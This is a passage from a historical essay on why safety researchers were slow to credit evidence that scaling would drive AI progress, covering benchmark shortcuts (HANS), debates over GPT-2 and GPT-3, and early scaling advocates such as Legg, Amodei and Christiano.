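That seems a fair way to keep score, but the problem with Carey's argument was its input. He took the best available estimate of the trend and showed that the trend had to end. He did not take the weaker step of concluding that rapid progress would end once compute stopped growing tenfold a year. That conclusion depended on how much performance would suffer if compute grew fourfold a year instead, and in 2018 hardly anyone in the safety community was asking about that.

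### Training costs in 2026

The November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year. Combined with the 49 per cent yearly gain in performance per dollar, that implies 5.2-fold yearly growth in compute, which is roughly consistent with the 5-fold estimate. Carey had assumed that costs were rising five- to eightfold a year.

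The largest training run of known size, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI. This is 5.8 million petaflop/s-days, slightly below Carey's median estimate for an eighteen-year human childhood. If OpenAI's trend had continued, someone would have run an experiment of that size by about 2021 rather than in 2025.

Carey's ceilings on spending look low now. He doubted that a company could spend more than $20 billion on a single experiment, because that was the whole research budget of Amazon or Google. Epoch AI reports that by 2026 investment in AI was approaching $1 trillion a year, about the figure OpenAI gave in 2018 for the entire world's spending on computer hardware. This total doesn't directly test Carey's limit, because most of the money doesn't go into training any one model, and final training runs are only a minority of what companies spend on compute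 for research and development. But he based his limit on companies' 2018 budgets, and budgets have since grown along with the returns.

A version of his argument has since reappeared with larger numbers. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, half as fast as the compute used in leading training runs. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the total by taking a larger share of it, but Epoch AI expects that within a few years their growth may depend much more on how many chips the world can make. Longer training runs have also contributed, with the length of leading runs growing about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, however, and Epoch AI estimates that leading runs will reach that length around 2027. Developers would then have to add chips even faster or let compute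 growth slow.

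## Doubts that benchmark and language-model gains measured progress towards AGI

Carey and Garfinkel accepted that AI had improved a great deal since 2012 and argued about what the improvement had cost. Other sceptics doubted the improvement itself. Networks kept setting benchmark records, but a program can do well on a test without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. Test questions often contain accidental clues to the answers, and a network that relies on these clues fails when someone alters the questions slightly. Researchers who compete on one test for years also tend to tune their systems to it. Anyone who thought these problems explained the records could accept every published scaling curve as accurate without treating it as evidence of progress towards AGI.

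### A test that BERT passed by a shortcut

A good example is *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019), which appeared in February 2019, the month OpenAI announced GPT-2. It studied textual inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. BERT, a Google language model that researchers adapt to a task by training it further on examples, scored 84 per cent on MNLI, a standard test of textual inference.

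McCoy and colleagues suspected that BERT was using a shortcut, answering that one sentence implies another whenever the first contains every word of the second. This works for "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The actor paid the judge", but it fails if the second sentence is "The judge paid the actor". In MNLI's training data, the shortcut is right 2,158 times and wrong 261 times, an accuracy of 89 per cent where it applies.

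They therefore built a test, HANS, in which the shortcut and two narrower versions of it are wrong half the time. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Shortcut: answer yes if the second sentence… | BERT's score where the shortcut is right | BERT's score where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| uses only words from the first | 95% | 16% |
| is an unbroken run of words from the first | 99% | 4% |
| is a complete grammatical unit of the first | 98% | 16% |

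BERT averaged about 55 per cent over the whole test. It got none of the pairs right when the two sentences differed only by swapping subject and object, as in "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors". Three linguists averaged 97 per cent. Crowd workers averaged 76 per cent, but they did equally well whether the right answer was yes or no, so they weren't using the shortcut.

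BERT had done well on other tests of grammar, so it probably represented the difference between subjects and objects. McCoy and colleagues mostly blamed the training data. Only 261 of MNLI's 392,702 training pairs, about one in 1,500, contradict the main shortcut, and a network that got all of them wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. Branwen later made the same observation about pronouns in defence of scaling, arguing that the interesting abilities lie in the last small gains in prediction. In 2019 it was more natural to conclude that a network could do very well on average without ever learning those abilities.

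The experiment also showed how easily a system can be tuned to a test. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS to the training data, BERT's score on HANS rose to nearly 100 per cent. They then left some sentence types out of the added data and tested BERT on those. It handled several, but it scored 0 per cent on passive sentences where the right answer was yes, probably because every passive sentence in the added data had the answer no and BERT had learned this as a new shortcut.

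The important question for scaling was whether larger models would rely on shortcuts less, but McCoy and colleagues had tested only one size of BERT. A model's MNLI score did not reveal much about this either, since *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) reported that models with similar scores on the ordinary test varied widely on new kinds of examples. After GPT-3, *Generalization in NLI* (2021) compared "large" and "base" versions of BERT and two related models, and found that the large ones did consistently better on HANS, although going from the tiny BERT to the medium one made no difference. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) also found that larger BERT models tended to rely less on word overlap. The failure was real, but scale reduced it, and someone who tested only small models in 2019 would not have seen the improvement.

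### Yudkowsky's missing fire alarm

Yudkowsky had already given a more general reason to distrust milestones. He begins *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, published in October 2017, with a 1968 psychology experiment in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone reacted 75 per cent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky attributes the difference to people not wanting to look panicky. He argues that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but that nobody feels foolish about leaving when it sounds, because everybody knows that everybody else has heard it. He expected that there would be signs of AGI, like the smoke in the experiment, but that people would argue about them until it arrived.

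Skeptics could discount an impressive result because it is evidence about the task as well as the program. Some people once thought that a computer would need something close to general intelligence to beat the world chess champion. When Deep Blue did so in 1997, they mostly learned that chess didn't require general intelligence. The first impressive tasks that computers master will be those whose difficulty people overestimated most, so milestones should usually mean less than people expected. This seems right as a warning about any single benchmark, and MNLI, a test of language inference, is a good example.

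Yudkowsky made a partial exception for AlphaGo. He thought its methods looked fairly general, and he wrote that the learning ability of the human cortex now seemed easier to match with gradient descent and many processors than he had thought. This was a real concession to scale from the best-known advocate of the insight view, sixteen months before GPT-2. But he also thought AlphaGo's method obviously would not scale to AGI, and he said that nobody could know whether a Go victory typically comes ten years before AGI.

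Yudkowsky was equally critical of people who were confident that AGI was far away. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew two years later. Yudkowsky thought that experts judge how far off an advance is by how hard their work feels with current tools, and that outsiders know even less than the leading team. At one conference he asked a panel of prominent researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, they named a robot that unloads a dishwasher without breaking anything and a score of 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. The best score at the time was 50 to 60 per cent, and within months a paper reported up to 70.

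Yudkowsky also cited a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers. Some were asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they put a 50% chance on this happening within 44 years. Others were asked about every occupation, and their figure was 121 years. Yudkowsky concluded that the researchers were producing numbers without a model behind them. A commenter offered the less damning explanation that those asked about occupations had first dated several easier ones, and may have pushed the last date back to be consistent.

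If Yudkowsky was right, an outsider couldn't use benchmark scores to show that AGI was near or far. He did not think this excused waiting. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reprinted a passage in which he wrote that people could either act despite the uncertainty or act too late. But his argument also left little reason to collect better measurements. His examples were single milestones, whereas a learning curve yields a checkable forecast for the next, larger model. Even so, he expected that after each breakthrough nobody would know how many more were needed, and he could not have learned that from a forecast of the model's loss.

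One commenter, Sarah, who thought AGI was further off than Yudkowsky did, replied that seeing no sign of AGI was still weak evidence that nobody was close to building it. Another commenter proposed asking researchers to state in advance what would alarm them and what they were sure would not happen within a given number of years. Their answers would have been useful in later arguments about GPT-3.

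### Taylor's suspicion of short forecasts

Yudkowsky thought fear of embarrassment led experts to say AGI was distant, but Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, thought other incentives led people to say it was close. In her July 2019 essay "The AI Timelines Scam", she argued that short forecasts help to attract money and attention, so people should expect to hear too many of them. Milan_Griffes (2019), in a link post with the same title, highlighted a passage on how fear supports such forecasts. In the argument it discusses, if rivals such as DeepMind or China are about to build AGI carelessly, careful people must build it first and discuss their strategy in private. The passage describes these claims as resting on "scary stories" and very little evidence. The privacy makes this worse because outsiders can't read the argument to check it.

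One reader objected to calling reasoning a "scam" when it might be honest but unconsciously biased. The reader agreed that companies were probably too optimistic, but pointed out that a biased forecast isn't evidence for the opposite forecast. Most of the people with short timelines whom the reader knew worked at nonprofits, and many of those Taylor criticised were professors. This only partly answers the concern about bias, since nonprofits also raise money by describing urgent problems.

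Taylor's suspicion was reasonable for claims like Greg Brockman's testimony to Congress that AGI might be near, since his company was raising money to build it. It applies much less to measurements. Baidu had a commercial interest in deep learning, but anyone with a few processors could check its curves on a small scale, and Rosenfeld and colleagues had fitted similar curves on much smaller budgets. Distrusting everything that came from a company would have meant rejecting the measurements along with the forecasts.

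### The reception of GPT-2 and GPT-3

Some people in or near the safety community saw GPT-2 as more than another benchmark record. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and widely read blogger, wrote "GPT-2 As Step Toward General Intelligence" within days of the announcement. He pointed out that a program trained only to predict text had picked up traces of other skills, such as summarising and crude translation, and suggested that human abilities might also come from prediction. He did not claim that GPT-2 was close to AGI. Much of the other discussion was about whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model.

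The blogger nostalgebraist, who worked on language software and ran a Tumblr bot based on GPT-2, was another early enthusiast. Yet days after the GPT-3 paper came out in May 2020, nostalgebraist (2020) published a review called *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*. The blogger argued that GPT-3 was just a larger version of GPT-2, which had shown what larger transformers could do when few people knew. By 2020, in nostalgebraist's view, everyone knew this, and other groups had already reached 17 billion parameters.

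Nostalgebraist also criticized the paper's use of benchmarks. GPT-2's modest scores had been interesting because nobody had prepared it for the tests, but Brown and colleagues now seemed to care about the scores themselves. Nostalgebraist saw this as a case of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. On one set of language tests, GPT-3 did better with one worked example than with none, but adding more did little. The arithmetic prompt contained fifty solved problems, and it was hard to see what the fiftieth could teach that the first forty-nine had not. A more interesting experiment got almost no attention. GPT-3 was given the definition of an invented word and used it correctly in a sentence in all six attempts, a task that had troubled earlier language programs.

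Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI forecasting, replied that the GPT-2 paper had in effect predicted that larger models would be more general and more impressive, and that OpenAI had now confirmed it. nostalgebraist agreed that the trend had continued but, unlike Kokotajlo, did not consider this news, saying that any practitioner would have extrapolated it. It was clearly news for someone estimating when AGI would arrive, because a trend that holds over another hundredfold increase in size is more likely to hold over the next.

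When questioned, nostalgebraist gave a better reason for doubt. The loss had fallen smoothly up to 175 billion parameters, but scores on individual tasks had no regular relationship to it. Some, including those on most of the reading-comprehension tests, had nearly levelled off well below the scores of models trained for the task. Others were too noisy to show a trend, and a few, such as those for translation, were still improving. nostalgebraist concluded that people would always prefer training a model for their task to giving it a few examples in a prompt. That prediction has not held up, since most people now use language models by typing an instruction.

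It is unclear how typical the review was. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern Branwen (2022) recalls that "disappointing" was the consensus, and that within six months researchers were claiming to have expected GPT-3 all along. Branwen gives no count of opinions and had an interest in telling the story this way, having defended scaling when it was less popular. The replies to nostalgebraist show that at least some forum readers were impressed from the start.

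### What a lower loss buys

nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, set out the doubts more fully. The essay grants that loss will keep falling as developers add data and compute, that it may fall all the way to the true unpredictability of text, and that a model that good would have a large share of human abilities. The disagreement is about the rate. If a tenfold increase in scale makes a model noticeably more capable, scaling matters soon. If it takes a hundred tenfold increases, it will never matter.

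People who thought the rate of progress was high relied on GPT-3 being more capable than GPT-2, and their evidence came mostly from prompts. A model can score higher on a prompted test because it does the task better or because it recognises the task more often. Another blogger, janus, had found that when GPT-3 failed to translate French without examples, it often hadn't attempted a translation at all. It seemed that GPT-3 could already translate, and the examples showed it that translation was the task. The wording of the prompt also affected results. In a test by janus, GPT-3 sorted lists of five numbers correctly 28 per cent of the time after a plain description of the task, and 76 per cent when the prompt looked like programming documentation.

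nostalgebraist therefore preferred to train a model on the task before testing it, much as a psychologist puts food at the end of a maze to find out what a mouse can do. On most of the tests in the GPT-3 paper, a version of BERT with such training did about as well as GPT-3 with prompts, although it was 500 times smaller. Either GPT-3 could do much more than its scores showed, or all that extra size had bought very little, and nostalgebraist thought nobody knew which.

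In the essay, nostalgebraist guessed that larger models mainly made fewer mistakes at things small ones could already do, without gaining new strengths. Training penalises a model's worst predictions most, so even a small model should become passable at almost everything, and abilities should improve gradually. The only exception nostalgebraist knew of at first was arithmetic. By the time the draft went online in November 2021, early results from BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of tasks, included two on which scores jumped at around 100 billion parameters, and nostalgebraist added a note to say so.

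In a comment, janus explained how gradual improvement could produce a jump. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right with probability p completes the task with probability p¹⁰⁰:

0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00003

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

As accuracy per step rises from 90 to 99.9 per cent, the model goes from almost never finishing a task with many steps to usually finishing it. nostalgebraist had not considered this argument before, and replied that writing ordinary text also takes many steps and yet had improved smoothly. This is partly because one odd word doesn't ruin a paragraph. So whether an ability appears suddenly depends on how much a single error matters in the task and on how accurate the model already was, and the loss curve shows neither.

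### Branwen and Christiano on whether the curves predicted GPT-3

The same question divided people who took scaling seriously. In late 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano debated whether AI would progress gradually or in leaps, and Christiano said that GPT-3 was much closer to what he had expected than to what Yudkowsky had. A forecaster who agreed with him posted a chart of perplexity results on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. A perplexity of 20 means that a model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. GPT-3 was only a year or two ahead of the trend, which the forecaster did not find very shocking.

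Even Branwen criticized the chart. Branwen accepted that a line through perplexity scores could predict the next score, but questioned whether it could predict the size at which a model would learn from examples in its prompt, write useful programs or break into computers. Branwen asked whether anybody had written in 2018 that a model with 1.5 billion parameters would behave as GPT-2 did, and that learning from prompts would follow with another tenfold increase or so. The forecaster knew of nobody who had, but thought this was a much more specific demand than predicting GPT-3's general level of performance.

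Christiano called Branwen's picture of trend-followers a straw man, because they usually extrapolate scores on tasks they care about, not just perplexity. He agreed that people were legitimately surprised by how capable large language models were. He thought the lesson of GPT-3 was that the trends had continued despite pessimists' weakly argued predictions that they would break. He also offered to make predictions about benchmarks, revenue or jobs. Yudkowsky sided with Branwen. He thought the important events were milestones that no one knew how to place on a smooth curve, and he found it hard to turn them into bets.

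Separating loss from abilities resolves part of the disagreement. The curves predicted GPT-3's loss, which Branwen never denied, but not its abilities, and Christiano's side produced no forecast from before 2020 that had predicted them. The remaining question is how closely abilities follow loss. The forecaster cited a Google study in which human ratings of a chatbot's sensibleness and specificity rose almost in a straight line as its perplexity fell. That is decent evidence for broad measures of quality, but Branwen was asking about particular abilities, and arithmetic had clearly not followed the same pattern. Developers also increase model size in large steps, so an ability that would have improved steadily over a range of sizes can seem to appear suddenly.

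A safety researcher in 2019 had less evidence than either of them, because GPT-3 did not yet exist. Anyone who said that the curves didn't show what larger models would do was right. But many sceptics took this as a reason to expect little from a thousandfold increase, when it was a reason to be very uncertain.

### Which doubts held up

The complaint about benchmarks has held up best. In 2026, seven years after HANS and with far more money depending on the scores, OpenAI's audits found many flawed tasks in leading coding benchmarks. The stronger claim, that networks would keep relying on shortcuts at any size, held up less well, since the large versions of BERT and two related models did better on HANS than the base versions. nostalgebraist was right that prompts measured GPT-3's abilities poorly, but expected too little from its successors.

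Flaws in a benchmark distort the trend in its scores, but they don't necessarily reverse it. Suppose the answer key wrongly rejects correct solutions to a fifth of the tasks. If a model's true success rate is s, its reported score is

0.8 × s

If a fifth of a benchmark's questions are faulty and no model can score on them, an improvement from 50 to 90 per cent looks like one from 40 to 72. No model can score above 80, so progress will seem to stop there even if the models keep improving. Leaked questions raise scores instead. If a model has memorised the answers to a fifth of the questions, a true rate of 50 per cent becomes a score of 60.

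A language model's loss doesn't depend on a separate answer key, because the text itself supplies the right answers. Researchers can still measure it wrongly, for instance by letting some of the test text into the training data, but a faulty test case in a coding benchmark has no effect on it. A flawed benchmark does weaken the claim that a lower loss brings new abilities, because benchmarks supply much of the evidence for that claim. HANS could not have shown that the Baidu curves were wrong, but it gave people a good reason to ask what a model with a lower loss had learned. Before GPT-3, the way to find out was to train larger models and test them.

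## The few who bet on scaling early, and why their view spread slowly

Some people in or near the safety community expected scaling to matter years before GPT-3, though hardly any of them got the idea from a published learning curve. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and the forum writer Jacob Cannell argued mainly from comparisons with the brain. Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, both of OpenAI, had seen networks improve as they made them larger. Paul Christiano claimed only that the chance of scaling working was high enough to plan for.

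### Legg's date for human-level AI

Legg wrote his doctoral thesis on the theory of superintelligent machines and won a prize from the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. For about ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AGI for 2025. In a December 2009 blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he kept 2025 as his most likely year, gave 2028 as his average, and said he was 90 per cent confident of a date between 2018 and 2036.

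Legg based part of his case on a hardware trend, much as Moravec had. He plotted the speed of the fastest supercomputers over fifty years and expected them to reach 10¹⁸ operations per second by 2020. He concluded that computing power would probably not be the obstacle, and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. He looked to neuroscience for these. Experts told him they already had a good idea of how the brain does reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards). They understood the cortex much less well, but he guessed that within ten years deep belief networks, an early kind of deep neural network, and similar methods would be powerful enough to do the cortex's job in an AGI.

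*Halloween nightmare scenario early 2020s* (2009), a blogger's report of a talk Legg gave that autumn, lists much the same assumptions. It also mentions MC-AIXI, a program that was part of his evidence about algorithms. MC-AIXI had taught itself to play tic-tac-toe and solve some simple prediction problems, which was a very small step towards AGI.

Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk, objected to the 90 per cent figure. He argued that if people with similar knowledge gave very different dates, Legg needed to explain why they were wrong. Legg answered that few people followed neuroscience, AGI and hardware together, and that those he had asked mostly agreed with him, though he admitted that his sample was probably biased. Shulman seems to have been right that the range was too narrow. In a 2011 interview Legg gave a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50 per cent by 2028 and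 90 per cent by 2050, leaving far more room for a late arrival, though that December he described his forecast as unchanged.

Legg staked his career on this view. Around the turn of 2010, he wrote in *The Teenies* that he and a few colleagues were looking for money for an AGI project and doubted that venture capitalists were the right people to ask first. He founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. He regarded this work as compatible with safety. In a forum argument, he said his aim was to "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI", because that was probably the one that would matter. He thought the Singularity Institute was relying entirely on a single provably correct design, and that this would almost certainly fail.

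Several of his supporting predictions were wrong. The fastest supercomputer of 2020 managed less than half the speed he had forecast, and none officially passed 10¹⁸ until 2022. In *The Teenies* he also predicted that the market for graphics cards would collapse during the 2010s, because the cards would become better than gamers needed. He softened this within weeks, after working out that three-dimensional displays, higher resolution and better graphics could together use up a hundredfold improvement. He had just read that graphics cards could train large deep belief networks about 100 times faster than ordinary processors, the ability that made these chips so valuable, but he still based his sales forecast on video games.

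In 2011 he also expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years. It would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, and would have learned nearly all of these abilities. By 2019 separate systems could do each of these things, but nobody had combined them. DeepMind's Gato came close in 2022. It was a single network that could caption images, chat, play video games and control a robot arm, but it had no hearing.

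Legg's main forecast is still open. *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence* (2016) put him at the optimistic end of a range of prominent researchers. In 2011 he described his forecast as a log-normal distribution, a curve with a long tail of late dates. It had a peak at 2025 and an average of 2028, which puts its midpoint in about 2027 if the curve starts at the end of 2011. The Decoder reports in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* that he gives even odds of "minimal AGI" by 2028, meaning an agent that can do the mental tasks most people typically do. He expects "full AGI", which could also do things like develop new scientific theories, three to six years after that.

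Legg's dates have held up well, but his reasons have held up less well because large language models draw little on the neuroscience that impressed him. He also gave other researchers no curve to check, and in 2009 he thought the hard part was finding the missing algorithms. His forecast contained almost no evidence about scaling, so a safety researcher who found it unconvincing wasn't ignoring such evidence.

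### Cannell's brain as a learning machine

In June 2015 Cannell published a long essay on LessWrong, "The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine". It attacked the theory that the mind is a collection of specialised modules, each designed by evolution for its own job. Cannell argued that the cortex runs much the same learning algorithm everywhere, and that adults have learned most of what they can do. He relied on studies in which one area of cortex takes over another's normal work, and on similarities between the visual cortex and networks trained on images.

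This contradicted the expectation that an insight was missing and favoured the scaling advocate's explanation of why humans outdo chimpanzees. The essay appeared on the forum where Yudkowsky had published his doubts about neural networks, so his readers could easily have found it.

Cannell risked little more than his reputation on the essay, although he later founded Vast.ai, a company that rents out graphics chips. The essay's weakness was that the brain being a general learner doesn't show how fast an artificial one improves with size. A reader in 2015 could agree with him about the cortex and still not know whether the necessary network was ten times too big to build or a billion times. Cannell also expected AGI to come from copying the brain's design more closely than OpenAI did. He came nearer to a scaling law in 2022, when he proposed that the intelligence of both brains and networks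 is roughly proportional to the total compute used to train them, and gave a 75 per cent chance of AGI by 2032.

### Sutskever, Amodei and the "big blob of compute"

Sutskever, one of the three creators of AlexNet, helped build a translation system out of large general-purpose networks in 2014. In a talk about that system, he said that a very big network trained on a large data set was guaranteed to succeed. The claim was public, but it concerned tasks with plenty of labelled examples, which are a long way from AGI. In 2015 he left Google to help found OpenAI. In 2025 he described the years from 2020 as an age of scaling that was giving way to another age of research, so he no longer thinks that scaling up existing methods is enough.

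Amodei came to the same idea through speech recognition. He was new to AI when he joined Andrew Ng's group at Baidu in late 2014. His assignment was to build the best system he could, and he had a lot of data and chips. In *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough* (2023), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he recalls seeing very consistent patterns as he added layers, trained for longer and varied the data. At first he assumed the patterns were peculiar to speech. Then, shortly before OpenAI started, he met Sutskever, who told him that the models "just want to learn" if people give them good data and room to work in and keep out of the way. Amodei concluded that he had seen a general phenomenon.

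Amodei checked this on other problems, including the video game Dota and robotics. Many people considered robotics a counterexample because robots had too little data to learn well. He tested whether performance improved in the usual way within the data they had, and found that it did. This test was sensible because a shortage of data limits how far along a learning curve researchers can go, but doesn't change the curve's shape.

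He wrote the idea up in an internal OpenAI memo called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". His fullest account of it is in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), another interview with Patel. The memo argued that clever new methods matter much less than researchers think, and as he remembers it, it listed seven things that do matter:

- the amount of raw compute
- the quantity of data
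- the quality of the data, which should cover a broad range
- the length of training
- an objective that can go on being useful at any scale, such as predicting text or winning a game
- two items to do with normalisation and conditioning, which keep the numbers inside the network stable so that training doesn't break down.

The memo was about AI systems in general. Amodei had robots and game-playing programs in mind as well as language models, and OpenAI's first GPT was one project among several.

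This is excellent advice to engineers, but it is rather hard to refute as a hypothesis, because if a larger model fails to improve, somebody can blame the data, the objective or the numerical stability. As Amodei describes it, the memo also contains no exponents or dates. An outsider who had obtained a copy in 2017 would have learned what a well-placed researcher believed, but would still have needed something like the Baidu curves to judge whether he was right.

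Amodei dates the memo to 2017 and says that GPT-1 had just come out, but OpenAI published GPT-1 in June 2018, so either he saw it early or the memo is later than he remembers. He has also given different dates for when he became convinced. In Fridman's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* (2024) he places it between 2014 and 2017. In *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023) he says the decisive moment was GPT-2, in 2019. In the 2026 interview with Patel he recalls thinking in 2019 that there was "maybe" a 50 per cent chance. These accounts can all be true if he was sure early on that larger models would keep improving but unsure for longer how far that would lead. But he gave all of them after scaling had made him famous, which is a good reason to prefer the more modest version.

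He also admits some mistakes. After GPT-3 he thought that models had largely grasped the essence of language, and wondered whether adding reinforcement learning would be more efficient than making them bigger. Making them bigger kept working for longer than he had expected. He had once pictured intelligence as a single scale on which all humans sit close together, and was surprised when models became superhuman at some tasks while remaining poor at others. The claim that cleverness doesn't matter also needs qualifying. He told Patel in 2023 that the slope would have been different with the recurrent networks people used before the transformer, so at least one new method was apparently important.

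### Christiano's case for planning on 10 per cent

Christiano's "Prosaic AI Alignment", published in November 2016, is probably the most useful thing anyone in the safety community wrote about scaling before GPT-3. By prosaic AGI he meant a system that can replicate human behaviour and is built without any fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. He thought there was a reasonable chance of this, more than 10 per cent. The essay contains no learning curves, and his evidence was general. He saw no convincing argument against prosaic AGI, and over thirty years learning algorithms with lots of data and computation had done surprisingly well compared with programs whose designers tried to understand how to think.

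Christiano then argued that prosaic AGI should probably be the largest focus of alignment research, even if the chance of it was only 10 per cent. He expected prosaic AGI, if it was possible at all, to have a significant chance of arriving within 10 to 20 years. He also guessed that an hour of alignment work was perhaps ten times as important if AI came within 15 years as if it came later, because there would be fewer researchers and less time.

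Christiano didn't multiply these numbers together, but doing so shows how little confidence he needed. Suppose that prosaic AGI would always arrive within 15 years and any other kind would always arrive later, and let p be the probability of the prosaic kind. Working on it is as valuable as working on all the alternatives put together when

10 × p = 1 × (1 − p), so p = 1/11 ≈ 9 per cent

His "more than 10 per cent" is just above that. The supposition is generous, and if only half of the prosaic cases came early, the break-even point would rise to about 15 per cent. Even then, "everything else" consists of unknown designs, which nobody can do much work on. He also expected any AGI to use many of the same techniques, so the work would be useful even if something was still missing.

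One objection was that it was too early to start, because nobody knew what the systems would look like. Christiano answered that existing proposals depended only weakly on such details, and he limited how much could be lost by guessing wrong. If the most likely design has a 1 in 4 chance of being right, a researcher who works on it can expect a quarter of the benefit of knowing the design in advance, so waiting to find out makes an hour's work at most four times as valuable. That difference matters, but it is smaller than the factor of ten for working while time is short.

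Some people at MIRI objected more fundamentally that nobody could align prosaic AGI without first understanding intelligence much better. Christiano replied that it is very hard to be confident that a problem has no solution, since that is a claim about every possible approach. He added that if the problem was hopeless, proving it would also be valuable, because it might persuade AI researchers to change direction or governments to coordinate. This seems right, provided somebody makes an honest attempt at the proof.

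Christiano's argument doesn't depend on being confident in scaling. A researcher could find the Baidu curves discouraging, doubt that language models understood anything, give prosaic AGI one chance in eight, and still have good reason to work on it. So the doubts that kept people from believing in scaling didn't justify ignoring it. Christiano acted on his argument by joining OpenAI in early 2017. His main mistake was expecting prosaic AGI to come from reinforcement learning. His worked example was an automated company that maximises its profit, and he barely mentioned language models.

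### The safety researchers who built GPT-2 and GPT-3

At OpenAI, the people who worried about AGI were often the same ones who enlarged the models. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei, Legg, Tom Brown and two others published a method for training an AI from human preferences. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the better one, and the program learned to predict their choices and then to act in ways they would prefer. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such comparisons. In 2019 Christiano, Amodei, Brown, Irving and others applied the method to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Studying how people could guide an AI in ordinary language required a model that was reasonably good at language.

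Amodei also wrote the GPT-2 paper with five others. Brown later became the first author of the GPT-3 paper. In it, he and his colleagues credit Amodei with designing and leading the research, and call Sutskever an early advocate of scaling such models. They also report that Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish had predicted that a giant language model would keep improving.

Amodei has since defended this way of working. He told Midha that the best solutions to safety problems almost always involve AI itself, and that the theorists who worked on safety apart from AI development have not been that successful, though he wasn't sure others would think this fair. This continues his 2013 criticism of MIRI.

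Some people at OpenAI disagreed with Amodei about scale. The journalist Karen Hao describes the dispute in *Empire of AI* (2025), her history of the company, which the blogger henryaj quotes in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with ten thousand Nvidia V100 chips, and Amodei wanted to use all of them for one new language model. Many researchers doubted it would work. Others thought growing the models gradually would be more scientific and more predictable. Amodei insisted, and other leaders backed him.

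The case for scaling up gradually was better than it looks now, because intermediate model sizes would have helped show where new abilities appeared. More important for the safety community, even colleagues who worked in the same building as Amodei and could ask him about his results over lunch weren't convinced, and people in Oxford or Berkeley had much less information.

### What outsiders could see

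Much of the evidence that persuaded the early believers was never published. Amodei told Fridman that he didn't measure things precisely at Baidu and that he and his colleagues formed an informal sense of the pattern. His speech-recognition paper showed one learning curve for one task, but he was convinced by seeing the same pattern repeat across speech, games, robots and text.

Amodei had also played with the models. He remembers giving GPT-2 a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern. It was in effect fitting a line through the numbers, though badly, and nobody had trained it to. When given five English sentences with their French translations, it would try to translate a sixth, with results hardly better than looking up each word in a dictionary. Amodei and his colleagues were amazed that it had understood the task at all, while others saw a poor translation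 program. The published paper included the weak translation scores, so secrecy does not explain the disagreement.

Career pressures also had some influence. Amodei thinks he was lucky that Baidu asked him for the best system rather than a new idea, since a young academic has to invent something that looks clever, and "we made it bigger" doesn't look clever. Legg had noticed in 2009 that most of the AGI researchers he knew kept the subject out of their papers for fear that other academics would call them cranks. Both men offer only their own impressions, but the ordinary pressures they describe would have kept a belief in scaling out of print without anyone deciding to hide it.

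The memo stayed inside OpenAI, as company memos usually do, and so did much other material. In April 2026 Tech Brew reported that the *New Yorker* had drawn on more than 200 pages of previously undisclosed notes that Amodei took while he worked there. The reporting concerns OpenAI's commitments to safety, so the notes may contain little about learning curves.

### Three policies on publication

Some secrecy was deliberate. In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to keep publishing most of its research for the time being, but warned that safety and security concerns would reduce this in future. It cited that passage in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2 and withheld the full model. It released a version with 124 million parameters that month, larger ones in May and August, and the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November.

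This staged release probably did little to hide the evidence for scaling. OpenAI withheld the larger models and the training data to prevent fake news and spam, but it published the paper at once, with results for all four sizes. On the LAMBADA last-word test, perplexity fell from 35 for the smallest model to under 9 for the largest, and OpenAI noted that even the largest had not yet fitted its training text as well as it could. OpenAI published its scaling laws in January 2020, so the Charter evidently didn't stop it from describing the most useful thing it knew about building larger models.

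MIRI's 2018 policy of keeping new results internal by default went further. MIRI adopted it partly because a better understanding of intelligence might help others build AGI sooner, and partly because researchers think more freely when they don't have to consider at every step whether an idea is safe to share. The policy covered MIRI's own discoveries, so its researchers could still discuss a paper that Baidu had already posted online.

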